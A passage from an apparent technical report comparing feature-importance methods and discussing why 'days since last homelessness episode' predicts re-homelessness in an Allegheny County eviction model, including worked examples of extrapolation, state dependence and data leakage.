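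Hooker and Mentch (joined by Siyu Zhou in the 2021 journal version) attribute misleading permutation scores to extrapolation, which means prediction far from the training data. In their smallest experiment, the outcome depends on only one feature, and a useless feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it. No training record combines a high value of one with a low value of the other, but shuffling creates many that do. For those records, each tree in a forest uses training cases from either the high end or the low end of the data, so predictions can jump when only the useless feature changes, which makes that feature look important.

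Hooker and Mentch's main simulation has ten features with known weights. Five have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 2,000 records and independent features, a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network all ranked the features correctly. When two of the features with weight 1 were given a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked these two above the other three features with weight 1, and often above the feature with weight 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly because the true relationship was linear, so the model could extrapolate safely.

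In a variant where the true weight of the correlated pair was 0.8, larger samples eliminated the error when the correlation was low. When the correlation was high, the error shrank but was still present with 5,000 records.

Real data can show the same problem. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house values. The share of land zoned for large lots had the highest permutation score, about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible records, the score fell to 0.72. Their random forest was much less affected, probably because a tree's predictions are averages of training outcomes and so stay within the range of those outcomes.

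Overlapping columns can score too high because shuffling one creates impossible records, or too low because the model can get some of the same information from the others. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organs and survival after transplants, warns of errors in both directions. An agency with only the published score can't tell which effect is larger.

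### Shuffling among similar people

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, proposed conditional importance as a remedy. The analyst first groups people who are alike on the related features, then shuffles the column only within each group. For the days column, one group might be tenants with two past episodes and about 60 days homeless in total, whose values would be exchanged only with each other. Tenants with no history all have the same placeholder, so shuffling changes nothing for them.

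This measures what the dates add once the model has the rest of a person's history, which an ordinary shuffle barely touches. In the two-column example, everyone with the same B also has the same A, so the conditional importance of both is 0. For a linear model and normally distributed features with a variance of 1, Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the formula as

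conditional importance = 2 × β² × (1 − ρ²)

where β is the feature's weight and ρ its correlation with the related feature. With a weight of 1, the score is 2 when ρ is 0 and 0.38 when ρ is 0.9.

Researchers disagree about whether this drop is a flaw. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the lower number as the correct one. They repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature test, and their "ground truth" for the correlated pair falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Zhu and Apley object that the model uses the features just as much as before, and that a weak independent feature could now outrank them. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, says that a high score for a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one is "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance. That seems logically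 right to me, but a county still has to decide which concept it needs.

Finding enough similar people is difficult in practice. Matching the 240 tenants with a history on episodes, total days and shelter referrals soon leaves too few to compare, and no two tenants are alike on 7,000 features. Wider groups produce impossible records again. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, control this trade-off with a setting that moves the score closer to ordinary permutation importance or further from it, so two analysts using different settings can get different scores from the same forest. In the simulations in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, conditional scores could favour uncorrelated features and varied a great deal between runs. The calculation is also slow. Foote and Krizanc (2025),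 in *TRIP*, describe it as effective up to about 500 records and impractical for much larger samples.

Borgonovo and colleagues use a method that doesn't need groups. They convert all values to a bell-curve scale, predict the feature from the other columns, and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. Their proof that the new records are realistic assumes a particular smooth form of dependence between features. A column in which 94% of people share one placeholder value doesn't fit that assumption well.

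### Training again without the feature

Refit importance suits an agency that wants to know whether it could do without a column, for example because a data-sharing agreement is about to end. The analyst removes the column, trains a new model and compares the two models' errors on the same test data. Every record is real, so there is no extrapolation. In a variant, the analyst shuffles the column in the training data instead of removing it, which keeps the number of columns the same.

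Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear models, refit and conditional importance measure nearly the same thing, up to a factor of two. In their simulations, the two also ranked features in the same order for forests and neural networks. They also used real data to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a finished forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling, presumably because other features, such as the season, carry much of the same information.

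The current model may still rely on a feature whose refit score is zero. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the score compares two models, so it measures how much accuracy the training algorithm loses without the column, not how much either model relies on it. Refit scores for single columns also don't show an agency what would happen if it dropped several at once. In the two-column example, removing either column leaves the error unchanged, but removing both raises it by 1, because the new model can only predict the average for everyone. Shuffling both raises it by 2, because the old model then makes confident predictions from another person's data.

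Fisher and colleagues describe refitting a model without a feature as a test of whether the feature is necessary, as opposed to sufficient. The Allegheny study's one-column ranking tests sufficiency. Ranking by the date of the last service alone gave an average precision of 15%, fairly close to the forest's 20%. Vajiac and colleagues do not report the matching test of necessity, a forest trained without the days column. Testing all 7,000 features this way would take a great deal of computation, but testing a single feature takes only one extra round of training per test date.

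### Shuffling the whole history

An analyst can also treat all the history columns as one feature and shuffle them together. Each tenant then receives another tenant's complete homelessness history, so a person who receives 400 days since the last episode also receives the matching number of episodes and total days. Shuffling each column separately would create new contradictions and, in the two-column example, give a score of 1.5 instead of 2.

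The best way to find out how much a model relies on homelessness history as a whole is to remove or shuffle the history features jointly and then retrain. Hooker and Mentch call this the most reliable check they know of for importance hidden by overlap between features. Vajiac and colleagues report no grouped score, but one of their results suggests it would be high. Their forest identified 55% of the people who became homeless again and only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time.

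The grouped score doesn't separate recency's contribution from that of the other features in the group. It also depends on which columns the analyst includes. If referrals to homelessness services are left out of the group, the model can recover part of the history from them, and the score will be too low. Shuffling the group can still create impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with a history that began 20 years ago.

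### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a single person's score among the model's features, so they are useful to a caseworker who asks why a tenant ranks so high. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a payout among players who cooperated. The analyst adds the features to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the prediction changes when each feature is added. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all the orders. Each person's values add up to the difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction.

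Analysts usually rank features for the whole model by averaging the absolute values or squares over many people. Zhu and Apley point out that the totals then no longer add up in the same way.

The analyst must also decide what values to use for features that have not been added yet. The most popular software draws them from everyone in the data, which again creates impossible records. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in their Boston regression, where one house had a market value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a predicted value of 6.0, but its property tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. The calculation had included made-up houses with predictions as low as −1,000.

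Drawing the missing values from similar people avoids this, but then a feature can get credit for another feature's effect. For the model that uses only column A, drawing values from everyone gives an average squared Shapley value of 1 for A and 0 for B. Drawing them from similar people gives 0.25 for both. A county that used the second method could tell a tenant that the number of past episodes had raised their score when the model had used only the date.

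### A test for inflated scores

Foote and Krizanc check whether ordinary permutation scores are safe to use before resorting to a slower method. They add a column of random numbers to the data and train a forest. They then shuffle each feature in turn and measure how far the altered records lie from the training records in the same final groups of the trees. If shuffling a real feature produces larger distances than shuffling the random column, the forest is extrapolating. They use a permutation test to calculate a p-value for the difference, and a low value suggests that the ordinary scores may not be safe to use.

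In simulations with eight features and 500 records, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median for independent features was well above 0.5. The test also detected dependence between two uncorrelated features. A correlation of 0.25 was harder to judge because the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the scores were only slightly inflated. In one simulation where most features were correlated, the two independent features ranked last by ordinary permutation importance and first by conditional importance.

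The test stops working when there are many features, because all distances become similar. Foote and Krizanc tried up to 250 features with at most 150 records, and the p-values for dependent features rose until the test no longer flagged them. They suggest first combining features into a few summary columns. An analyst with 7,000 features would have to do the same, and would then have scores for the summaries but not for days since the last episode.

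### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley try to avoid both impossible records and the low scores of conditional importance. They divide a feature's range into short intervals. For each person in an interval, they compare the model's predictions at the interval's two ends, keeping the person's other values fixed. A tenant whose last episode was 410 days ago might get one prediction for 400 days and another for 420. Adding up these small changes across the range shows how the prediction varies with the feature, and the variance of the result is the importance score. The method needs only two predictions per person for each feature.

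They first tested the new scores, which are based on accumulated local effects, on neural networks trained on 200 records with two highly correlated features of about equal importance. Over 100 repetitions, permutation and Shapley scores varied two to four times as much, relative to their averages, as the new scores did. In the worst repetition for each method, the two features' Shapley scores were 0.689 and 0.005, and their accumulated local effects scores were 0.202 and 0.379.

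A larger test used 10,000 records and four features. Features 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.9. By design, features 1 and 2 should score about the same, feature 3 somewhat lower and feature 4 close to zero. The table gives the results for a random forest. The methods use different units, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
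| Accumulated local effects | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Permutation, training data | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Permutation, out-of-bag data | 610 | 58 | 72 | 0.3 |
| Shapley, values from everyone | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |
| Impurity importance | 21,699 | 17,288 | 40,400 | 227 |

For the forest, only accumulated local effects gave the intended order. Permutation and Shapley scores were also correct for a neural network that predicted equally well, which suggests that the forest's poor extrapolation caused the errors. The intended order depends on Zhu and Apley's own definition of importance, and supporters of conditional importance would define it differently. Borgonovo and colleagues built two other scores from local effects and found that one was still affected by extrapolation.

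This method would be hard to apply to the days column. Zhu and Apley choose intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of people, but 94% of the Allegheny tenants share the placeholder. One interval would have to stretch from the oldest real date to 9,999 days, and moving a tenant with no history across it would create another impossible record. An analyst could restrict the score to tenants with a past episode, but it would then show only how the model treats recent and older episodes, not how it separates people with a history from people without one.

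### What a recency score means under each method

The table assumes a model that includes days since the last episode along with the number of episodes and the total days homeless.

| Method | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Scrambling the dates makes this model less accurate, though impossible records may inflate the score. | The model makes little use of the dates, or it spreads the same information over several columns. |
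| Conditional | The dates improve predictions even among people with otherwise similar histories. | Other columns carry nearly the same information, or the groups are too small to shuffle. The model may still use the dates heavily. |
| Refit | A new model can't make up for the missing dates. | A new model predicts about as well without the dates. The current model may still rely on them. |
| Grouped, all history columns | The model relies on homelessness history. The share due to recency is unknown. | The model ranks people mostly on other information, or related columns are missing from the group. |
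| Shapley, values from everyone | The dates change many people's scores by a lot, though impossible records may inflate the effect. | The dates change scores little, possibly because related columns share the credit. |
| Shapley, values from similar people | The dates, or columns related to them, change many people's scores. | Neither the dates nor related columns matter much, or many columns share the credit. |
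| Accumulated local effects | The model's predictions change a lot as the number of days changes. | The predictions change little with the number of days. If the analyst left out people with no history, the model may still separate them from everyone else. |

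## Why time since the last episode predicts so well

The number of days since a person's last homelessness episode, if calculated correctly, can predict the next episode for three legitimate reasons. It shows whether the person has ever been homeless. It separates people whose risk has always been high from those whose risk has always been low. And being homeless may itself make a person more likely to become homeless again. An importance score combines these three effects, but only the third would mean that preventing one episode lowers the chance of later ones.

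### The code for "never"

About 94% of tenants in the January 2019 cohort had no past episode, so the days column needs a placeholder value for them. Vajiac and colleagues do not report which value they used.

A large number such as 9,999 days places tenants with no history beyond the oldest real date, which is sensible because both groups have a low risk. Entering zero instead would ruin a one-column ranking by putting about 3,800 tenants with no history at the top, as if they had left a shelter that morning. A decision tree could still separate them by splitting off the zeros first, since the shortest real gap in the Allegheny data is about 120 days, but logistic regression could not because it has a single weight for the whole column.

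Even a sensible large placeholder can distort logistic regression. Suppose the 240 or so tenants with a history last had an episode 1,000 days ago on average. Their risk was 11%, compared with 1.2% for everyone else, so their odds of becoming homeless were about ten times as high. If the model spreads that difference evenly over the 9,000 days between 1,000 and 9,999, an episode 120 days ago raises the odds to only 1.4 times those for an episode 1,500 days ago. With a placeholder of 3,000 instead of 9,999, the factor would be 5. A real fit would also reflect the pattern among the 240 tenants, but the 3,800 placeholders would still affect it.

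A separate yes/no column for any past episode solves this, because the model can then use the days column only to compare people who have a date. Entering 1 divided by the number of days, with 0 for "never", also works, because a very old episode and no episode then get nearly the same value. Tree models work without either fix as long as the placeholder is larger than every real number of days.

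"Never" also means only "never on record". Allegheny County's data begin in January 2012, so a tenant whose only shelter stay was in 2010 gets the same code as a tenant who has always had a home.

### Two groups whose risk never changes

The days feature would predict well even if time had no effect on anyone. Suppose 10% of people average one episode a year, and the other 90% average one every 50 years. Each person's rate stays constant, and one episode has no effect on the next. For simplicity, episodes take up no time. The county can see the dates of people's episodes but not which group each person is in.

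The chance of at least one episode in the next 12 months is 1 − e^(−rate), which is 63.2% in the high-rate group and 2.0% in the low-rate group. For a person's last episode to have been t years ago, they must have had one at that moment and none since. The probability density for this is rate × e^(−rate × t). Bayes' rule multiplies it by the size of each group to give the odds that a person belongs to the high-rate group:

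odds = (0.10 × 1 × e^(−t)) / (0.90 × 0.02 × e^(−0.02t)) = 5.56 × e^(−0.98t)

For people whose last episode was three months ago, t is 0.25 and the odds of being in the high-rate group are 4.35 to 1, so 81.3% of them are in that group. Their average risk is 0.813 × 63.2% + 0.187 × 2.0%, or about 52%.

| Time since last episode | Share in the high-rate group | Average 12-month risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 81% | 52% |
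| 1 year | 68% | 43% |
| 3 years | 23% | 16% |
| 6 years | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10 years | 0.03% | 2% |

Nobody in this example has recovered. Only about one in 400 high-rate people goes six years without an episode, so almost everyone with a six-year gap was at low risk all along. A caseworker who saw only the first and last columns might wrongly conclude that people recover over time.

The same calculation shows why the length of the records matters. People with no recorded episode have an average risk of 2.0% when the records cover seven years, but 4.4% when they cover only one, because many high-rate people haven't had an episode yet. The oldest training examples in the Allegheny study date from January 2013, a year after the records begin, and the model treats "never" in those examples the same as "never" for a tenant with seven years of records.

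### Dates against counts

If risk really is constant, the number of episodes is a better predictor than the date of the last one. For a person with n episodes in seven years of records, the likelihood is proportional to

rateⁿ × e^(−7 × rate)

This formula uses the number of episodes but not their dates. In the two-group example, a person with one episode in seven years has a 12-month risk of 2.3%, compared with 16% for two episodes and 59% for three. A tenant whose only episode in seven years was three months ago therefore has a risk of 2.3%, even though the average for everyone whose last episode was three months ago is 52%. The average is so high because most people with such a recent episode have had several.

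If lasting differences between people were the whole explanation, the days column would add nothing once the model had a count of episodes over the full period. In Allegheny County, the days column ranked above the number of episodes in importance, which suggests that lasting differences are not the whole explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because some importance scores favour features with many different values. Vajiac and colleagues did not try ranking tenants by their number of homelessness episodes alone, which they could easily have compared with the 15% precision of ranking by date.

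The follow-up covered the 100 tenants whom the random forest ranked highest in May 2019. Of these, 25 became homeless within one year, 26 within two, 28 within three and 32 within four. If the list had been a mixture of the two groups above, with the same 25 in the first year, about 35 would have become homeless within two years and 42 within four. Instead, most of the tenants who became homeless did so in the first year, and most of the rest had still not become homeless after four. A small group may have had a rate well above one a year, or the risk may have faded as people's circumstances changed. The pandemic also disrupted evictions during the second year of the follow-up, from May 2020 to May 2021, so this one list isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

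### When one episode leads to another

Economists have long faced the same problem with unemployment, because people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separated two explanations. In true state dependence, the experience changes the person's preferences, prices or options, so an otherwise identical person without that experience would behave differently later. In spurious state dependence, past experience predicts the future only because it reflects differences between people that existed beforehand.

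He illustrated this with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball from their own urn each period, and a red ball means the event happens.

1. Everyone has the same mix of balls and puts each ball back after drawing it. Past draws do not help to predict future ones.
2. People have different mixes, which never change. Past draws help to reveal a person's mix.
3. Everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn. This is true state dependence.
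4. Everyone starts with the same mix, and after each draw some of the balls are swapped at random, whatever colour came up. Past draws are informative, but old ones less so than recent ones.

The second urn represents the two-group example. The third urn would apply if people who lost a home also lost their job, their belongings or their good name with landlords, making another loss more likely. In a variant, the extra red balls disappear as soon as the person draws a black one, which represents a setback that a single stable period undoes. The fourth urn describes people whose rent, health and relationships change for reasons unrelated to any shelter stay. In this case, a recent episode is more informative than an old one, even between people with the same number of episodes and even though no episode has caused another.

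A county needs panel data, repeated records of the same people over time, to tell whether past episodes raise the risk of later ones or whether some people have a lastingly higher risk. A table of how many people had zero, one or two episodes is not enough, because either explanation can produce the same table. With panel data, the analyst predicts each period's outcome from the same person's earlier outcomes and gives every person their own intercept, a constant that absorbs their lasting level of risk. Without these intercepts, the model mistakes lasting differences in risk for an effect of earlier episodes, because high-risk people have more episodes both before and after any given date.

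The mistake can be large. Heckman studied married women's employment and found that past work affected current work among those past childbearing age, but that poor controls for personal differences "dramatically overstate" the effect. The unmeasured differences also resembled the fourth urn more than the second, because their correlation weakened as the time between observations grew. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) applies newer methods to labour market records of 5,097 young Americans from 2007 to 2010. Ignoring permanent personal differences made state dependence look about twice as large as it did when they were taken into account.

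An analyst can subtract personal intercepts out of a linear model, but they are harder to handle in a yes/no model. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) studies the minimum number of periods of data an analyst needs. The Allegheny County data cover plenty of periods but include few repeat episodes. Records of tenants who were never homeless can't show whether one episode leads to another, so most of the information would have to come from the roughly 240 tenants with a history of homelessness.

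Some evidence on homelessness comes from an Australian survey that interviewed disadvantaged people up to six times, at six-month intervals. Budría, Betancourt-Odio and Wirth (2023) used it in *Does Internal Locus of Control Get You Out of Homelessness?* They counted people as homeless if they were sleeping rough, in cars or squats, or in emergency accommodation, and 9.4% of the sample met this definition. After allowing for lasting personal differences, they found that being homeless at one interview raised the chance of being homeless at the next by about 5.9 percentage points. Homelessness at the first interview also predicted later homelessness, so lasting differences seem to matter as well.

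That effect is substantial compared with an average of 9.4%, but part of it may come from the interview schedule. Someone who stays homeless for eight months can be homeless at two interviews in a row without having a second episode. The Allegheny cohort excludes people who are already homeless, so the Australian figure may not apply to it.

A simpler check is to compare people who had the same number of episodes in a different order. If each person's risk is constant, a tenant who used shelters in 2012 and 2013 should be as likely to return as one who used them in 2017 and 2018. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* uses the same property, since without true state dependence the natural quantity to hold fixed is each person's total number of events. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) notes that failing such a check does not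 prove state dependence, because gradual changes in people's circumstances would also make the order matter. The check can therefore rule out the second urn but cannot distinguish the third from the fourth.

To choose between them, an analyst needs something that prevents episodes for reasons unrelated to a person's risk. Vajiac and colleagues cite a study of a Chicago helpline where funding for rental assistance was intermittent. People who called when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months than people who called when they were not. If researchers followed both groups for several more years and still found a gap in new episodes, that would support the third urn, provided the money itself had no lasting effect.

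### Time since the last offence

Criminologists have measured a similar decline in risk for people with criminal records. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) report considerable evidence that, after an initial period, the probability of reoffending falls steadily with time free of further contact with the justice system. According to an article from the National Institute of Justice, most detected reoffending happens within three years of an arrest. The article's question is how long a person must avoid reoffending before their risk is no higher than that of other people of the same age. In the two-group example, getting close to that point takes a little over six years, when the risk is 3%, compared with 2% for people with no record.

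Lasting differences would produce a decline of this shape, but so would changing circumstances, so the shape does not identify the cause. The two-group example should also not be taken too literally, because its curve falls from the first day, whereas the observed pattern holds only after an initial period is left out.

Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues derived what they call the reset principle from this research in *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022). Under this principle, an employer's background check should use a person's risk on the day of the check, not their risk when they last dealt with the justice system. The equivalent for homelessness is to recalculate the score on each prediction date. In the two-group example, a score fixed on the day of the last episode would stay at 54%, even though the person's risk falls to 16% after three years without another episode.

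In its guidance for employers, RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026) measures the time a person "has spent in society", which excludes time in prison. Homelessness models would benefit from the same correction. A tenant who spent eight of the past twelve months in jail or hospital had little opportunity to use a shelter then, but the usual count of days since the last episode includes those months as if the tenant had been safely housed.

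### Why other services work less well

In Allegheny County, ranking tenants by how recently they had used homelessness services worked better than ranking them by their last contact with other county services, though the published chart does not make clear by how much. If time since the last homelessness service worked as a predictor simply because people in trouble have recent contact with the county, the two rankings should have performed about equally well.

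The two-group example suggests why they didn't. A recent event is strong evidence of which group someone belongs to only if it is much more common in one group than in the other. Homelessness episodes are 50 times as frequent in the high-rate group. Suppose instead that the event is contact with a benefits office, which happens four times a year in the high-rate group and twice a year in the low-rate group. A last contact three months ago then implies a 12-month homelessness risk of 9%, barely above the overall average of 8%.

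Rare and serious events can still be useful. In the September 2021 cohort, the 100 highest-ranked tenants were 34 times as likely as the others to have ever had a recorded mental health crisis, and 100 times as likely to have had one in the past three years. These ratios describe only which people the model selected.

### What counts as an episode

Counting the days since the last episode requires a rule for where one episode ends and the next begins. In *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data*, Messier, Elliott and Seitz (2025) treated shelter stays in Calgary, Canada, as a single episode if the gaps between them were shorter than 30 days. Suppose a man stays in a shelter from 1 October to 10 March, then returns on 5 April for a week. The gap is 26 days, so he has had one episode under this rule but would have had two under a 14-day rule.

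The choice of rule changes the days column only if the analyst counts from the start of the episode. His last night in the shelter is the same under both rules, so the days since the end do not change. But on 1 June, the days since the start are 57 under the 14-day rule and 243 under the 30-day rule. Two agencies could use the label "days since last episode" for quite different quantities.

### Returning people who look new

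The column also depends on recognising people when they return. Calgary's system creates a new profile whenever somebody uses a new programme or shelter, and it does not merge profiles automatically. Staff of the Calgary Homeless Foundation searched by hand for duplicates of 326 randomly chosen profiles and found at least one for 266 of them. People with many profiles are more likely to turn up in such a sample, so the share of people with duplicates is lower than 266 in 326. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates cause some of the duplicates, and some people seem to give different details on purpose.

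Messier and colleagues linked 235,230 profiles by comparing scrambled versions of names and birth dates, so that no agency had to reveal them. With their most accurate method, the median time between a person's first and last shelter contact rose from 42 to 54.5 days, and the average number of stays per person rose from 98 to 117. They did not measure recency, but when a link is missed, a returning person either appears to have been away longer than they were or, if none of their old records are linked, gets the code for "never".

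Allegheny County connects its eviction records to its other data with a unique identifier, so it may lose fewer people through failed links. Still, if it failed to link one in five of the 240 tenants with past homelessness, about 48 people with an 11% risk would join the 3,800 with no history. That group's risk would rise only from 1.2% to 1.3%, which an analyst would hardly notice, but the ranking would miss about five people who later became homeless.

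Linking records too freely causes the opposite problem. When Messier and colleagues loosened their matching rules, the average number of stays per person jumped to 163, probably because the method had merged different people's records. A tenant who had never been homeless could then have a stranger's recent shelter stay on their record.

### How long a recorded problem lasts

Recency can also enter a model through rules about how long a recorded problem stays active. Pandey, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data*, used the 2016 health records of about 4.3 million veterans to predict who would become homeless in 2017. They excluded anyone with signs of homelessness in 2016 or the five years before, so the model could not use a recent homelessness episode as a predictor. They divided 2016 into quarters or half-years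 and, with clinicians, assigned each diagnosis or social problem one of four rules for how long it stayed active.

| Rule | Periods in which the problem counts as active | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic persistent | The period of the record and all later ones | Diabetes, alcohol use disorder |
| Recurrent time-limited | The period of the record and a limited time after, usually two quarters | Depression, legal problems, housing problems |
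| Ever-history | All periods, including earlier ones | Cancer |
| Episodic | Only the period of the record | Influenza, violence |

The rules replace a count of days with a yes-or-no value. Under the time-limited rule, a legal problem keeps its full weight for about six months and then drops to zero. The model treats a missing code as no evidence of a problem, so a veteran who never mentioned their debts looks the same as one who has none.

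Pandey and colleagues compared seven kinds of model over four prediction periods. They measured accuracy with PR-AUC, which roughly averages precision over lists of every length. A random ranking therefore scores about the base rate. In 27 of the 28 comparisons, data with time periods and persistence rules gave better scores than a plain record of whether each problem occurred at any point in 2016. The gains were usually small. The best 12-month model, which used XGBoost, improved from 6.47% to 6.72%, and the confidence intervals overlap substantially. A random ranking would score 1.19% on the same task.

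The rules contributed less than that. When the researchers kept the time periods but removed the rules, accuracy fell in 20 of the 28 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in two. Without them, the XGBoost model still scored 6.58%. The study's headline gain of 15 to 30% comes from adding social and behavioural information, such as housing, legal and money problems, which raised the same model from 5.43% to 6.72%. For people with no recent homelessness on record, knowing about these problems improved predictions much more than adjusting how long each one counted.

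## How future information gets into a recency feature

The legitimate reasons for a recency feature to predict well apply only if the analyst used just what the agency knew on the prediction date. With leakage, the feature also contains information the agency learned later.

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the label) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on the prediction. A shelter stay in March 2022 is a legitimate input for a score calculated in April 2022 but not for one calculated as of January 2022. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, summarises their scheme as separating illegitimate features from illegitimate training examples. Both can affect a recency feature, because an analyst can miscount the days since last service or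 use hindsight to choose the people in the data.

### Counting from the wrong date

Suppose an analyst wants to predict who will use a shelter in 2022. The prediction date is 1 January 2022, and the analyst downloads the data on 31 December 2022. By mistake, the code counts the days from each person's latest shelter entry to the download date instead of the prediction date. A person who entered a shelter on 1 June gets "213 days since last episode".

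But the entry on 1 June is the event the model is supposed to predict. Everyone with a value of 364 days or less used a shelter in 2022 and has a label of 1. Everyone else has a higher value or the placeholder for "never" and is labelled 0, so a tree needs only one split to get every case right.

With the same mistake in the January 2019 cohort, that split would remove all of the root's impurity, about 33 times as much as a valid split on past homelessness. All 70 tenants who became homeless would be in the top 100, so precision at 100 would be 70%, the highest possible.

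In live use, the download date and the prediction date are the same, so the model would rank everyone who used a shelter in the past year at the top. That list would look sensible to a caseworker because recent shelter use is a real predictor, so a county might not notice the leak until it compared its live results with the 70% from testing.

If the analyst counts days to the prediction date but forgets to remove later records, the person who entered a shelter on 1 June gets a value of −151 days. Negative values are easy to spot, unless the code turns them into zeros or drops the minus sign.

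Smaller leaks are harder to notice. Ghani, Walsh and Wang (2020), in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, write that a stand-in for the label is often easy to detect because performance is perfect, but an approximate one can produce a subtler improvement. Suppose the analyst accidentally includes one extra month of records. If shelter entries are spread evenly over the year, the feature reveals about 6 of the 70 labels. Precision at 100 might rise from 20% to 26% at most, which the analyst could easily mistake for the benefit of a better model.

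Events recorded at the same moment as the one being scored can leak into its features. Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, built a system to detect money laundering in about 1.56 million simulated payments. Each payment's features were supposed to use only earlier events, but automated tests found three faults that code review had missed. One counted events with the same timestamp as the scored payment as part of its past. Another gave every account's first payment a made-up history of one earlier payment, and the third mixed up an account's incoming and outgoing payments. Abolfadl says all three would have inflated the reported performance.

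Shelter records usually have dates rather than exact times, so the equivalent mistake is to count a stay on the prediction date as both a past event and a future one. Few people enter a shelter for the first time on any given day, but everyone already staying there may have a record for that date. Each of them would then get a recency of zero and a label of 1 from the same night's stay.

### Fields that later visits overwrite

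Early in the Allegheny project, Vajiac and colleagues found a leak involving residents' age, which seems to have little to do with homelessness. When a resident's age was missing, the researchers imputed it (filled in an estimate), and a separate feature recorded whether they had done so. This feature strongly predicted future homelessness.

The researchers found that the database updated ages in place and kept no earlier versions. When a person used a programme that recorded age, the new information went into the existing field. Some tenants had no recorded age on the prediction date but had one by the time the researchers received the data, because they had used a social service in between. A recorded age was therefore partly a sign of later service contact, which is more common among people who become homeless.

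Vajiac and colleagues do not report how many ages changed or how much the leak improved their results, but a made-up example shows how such a leak can improve results. Suppose that on 1 January 2019 the county had no age for 1,000 of the 4,036 tenants, and that 20 of those 1,000 were among the 70 who later became homeless. A missing age would then barely help predict homelessness, because the risk would be 2.0% for tenants without a recorded age and 1.6% for those with one. Over the next few years, shelters record the ages of all 20, and other services record the ages of 80 of the other 980.

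| Age field | Tenants on 1 January 2019 | Share who became homeless | Tenants at download | Share who became homeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 1,000 | 2.0% | 900 | 0% |
| Recorded | 3,036 | 1.6% | 3,136 | 2.2% |

When the data is downloaded, only tenants who did not become homeless have missing ages. In live use, the model would treat all 1,000 tenants with missing ages as safe, including the 20 about to become homeless.

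Race has a similar problem because it is more likely to be missing for people who have had little contact with the county. To address this, the researchers used only demographic information that the county collects at every interaction.

A recency feature causes more trouble when the database keeps only the date of each person's latest shelter contact. An analyst who notices dates after the prediction date might delete them. For the 26 tenants in the January 2019 cohort who became homeless again, the new visit would have overwritten the old date, so deleting the new date would leave them with no shelter history.

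The other 214 or so tenants with past homelessness did not become homeless in 2019, and they would keep their old dates unless they returned in a later year. The measured risk would then be 0% for tenants with past homelessness and about 1.8% for everyone else, when the true figures are 11% and 1.2%. Deleting the later dates would reverse the relationship. To calculate the feature correctly, the analyst needs a table with one row per stay, or a copy of the database saved on the prediction date.

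### Perfect scores in a student dropout model

Overwritten status fields can reveal the label completely. Paz (2025), in *When Administrative Networks Fail*, used records from the first three semesters to predict which of 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina would drop out. An early version of the model scored 1.00 on both AUC and F1 (which combines precision and recall). Perfect scores are implausible for human behaviour, so Paz checked the features.

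Two of the fields contained information from after the three semesters. One showed whether the student was still enrolled, and the other showed whether the student had graduated. None of the students marked as enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of those not marked as enrolled. Without these two fields, the AUC fell to 0.978 and the F1 score to 0.941.

The date of the student's last activity was the most important feature in the corrected model, with a score of 0.207. The date of last re-enrolment came second with 0.070. Paz states that every feature uses only information from the first three semesters but reports no separate check of the last-activity date.

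The ranking could be legitimate, since some students may already have stopped attending before the end of the third semester, and the date would correctly identify them. But if the date came from the university's current records, students who dropped out would have earlier dates than those who stayed, which is nearly the same information as the label. The published results do not show which explanation is right, but an AUC of 0.978 is high enough that the date needs checking.

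### Late entries, back-dated entries and open episodes

Agencies often record events late. Ghani and colleagues warn that an event can take a week, a month or even a year to appear in a database. Suppose a woman enters a shelter on 20 December 2021, but staff don't record the stay until 15 January. An analyst working with the data a year later correctly calculates that, as of 1 January, 12 days had passed since her last episode. The county could not have calculated this on 1 January itself, because its database would have shown an older date or none.

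Vajiac and colleagues tried to keep future information out by deciding when the county would have known each fact. In their example, a tenant has an eviction case in December 2018, but the court doesn't grant the order for possession until February 2019. A model trained on data up to 1 January 2019 can use the case but not the order.

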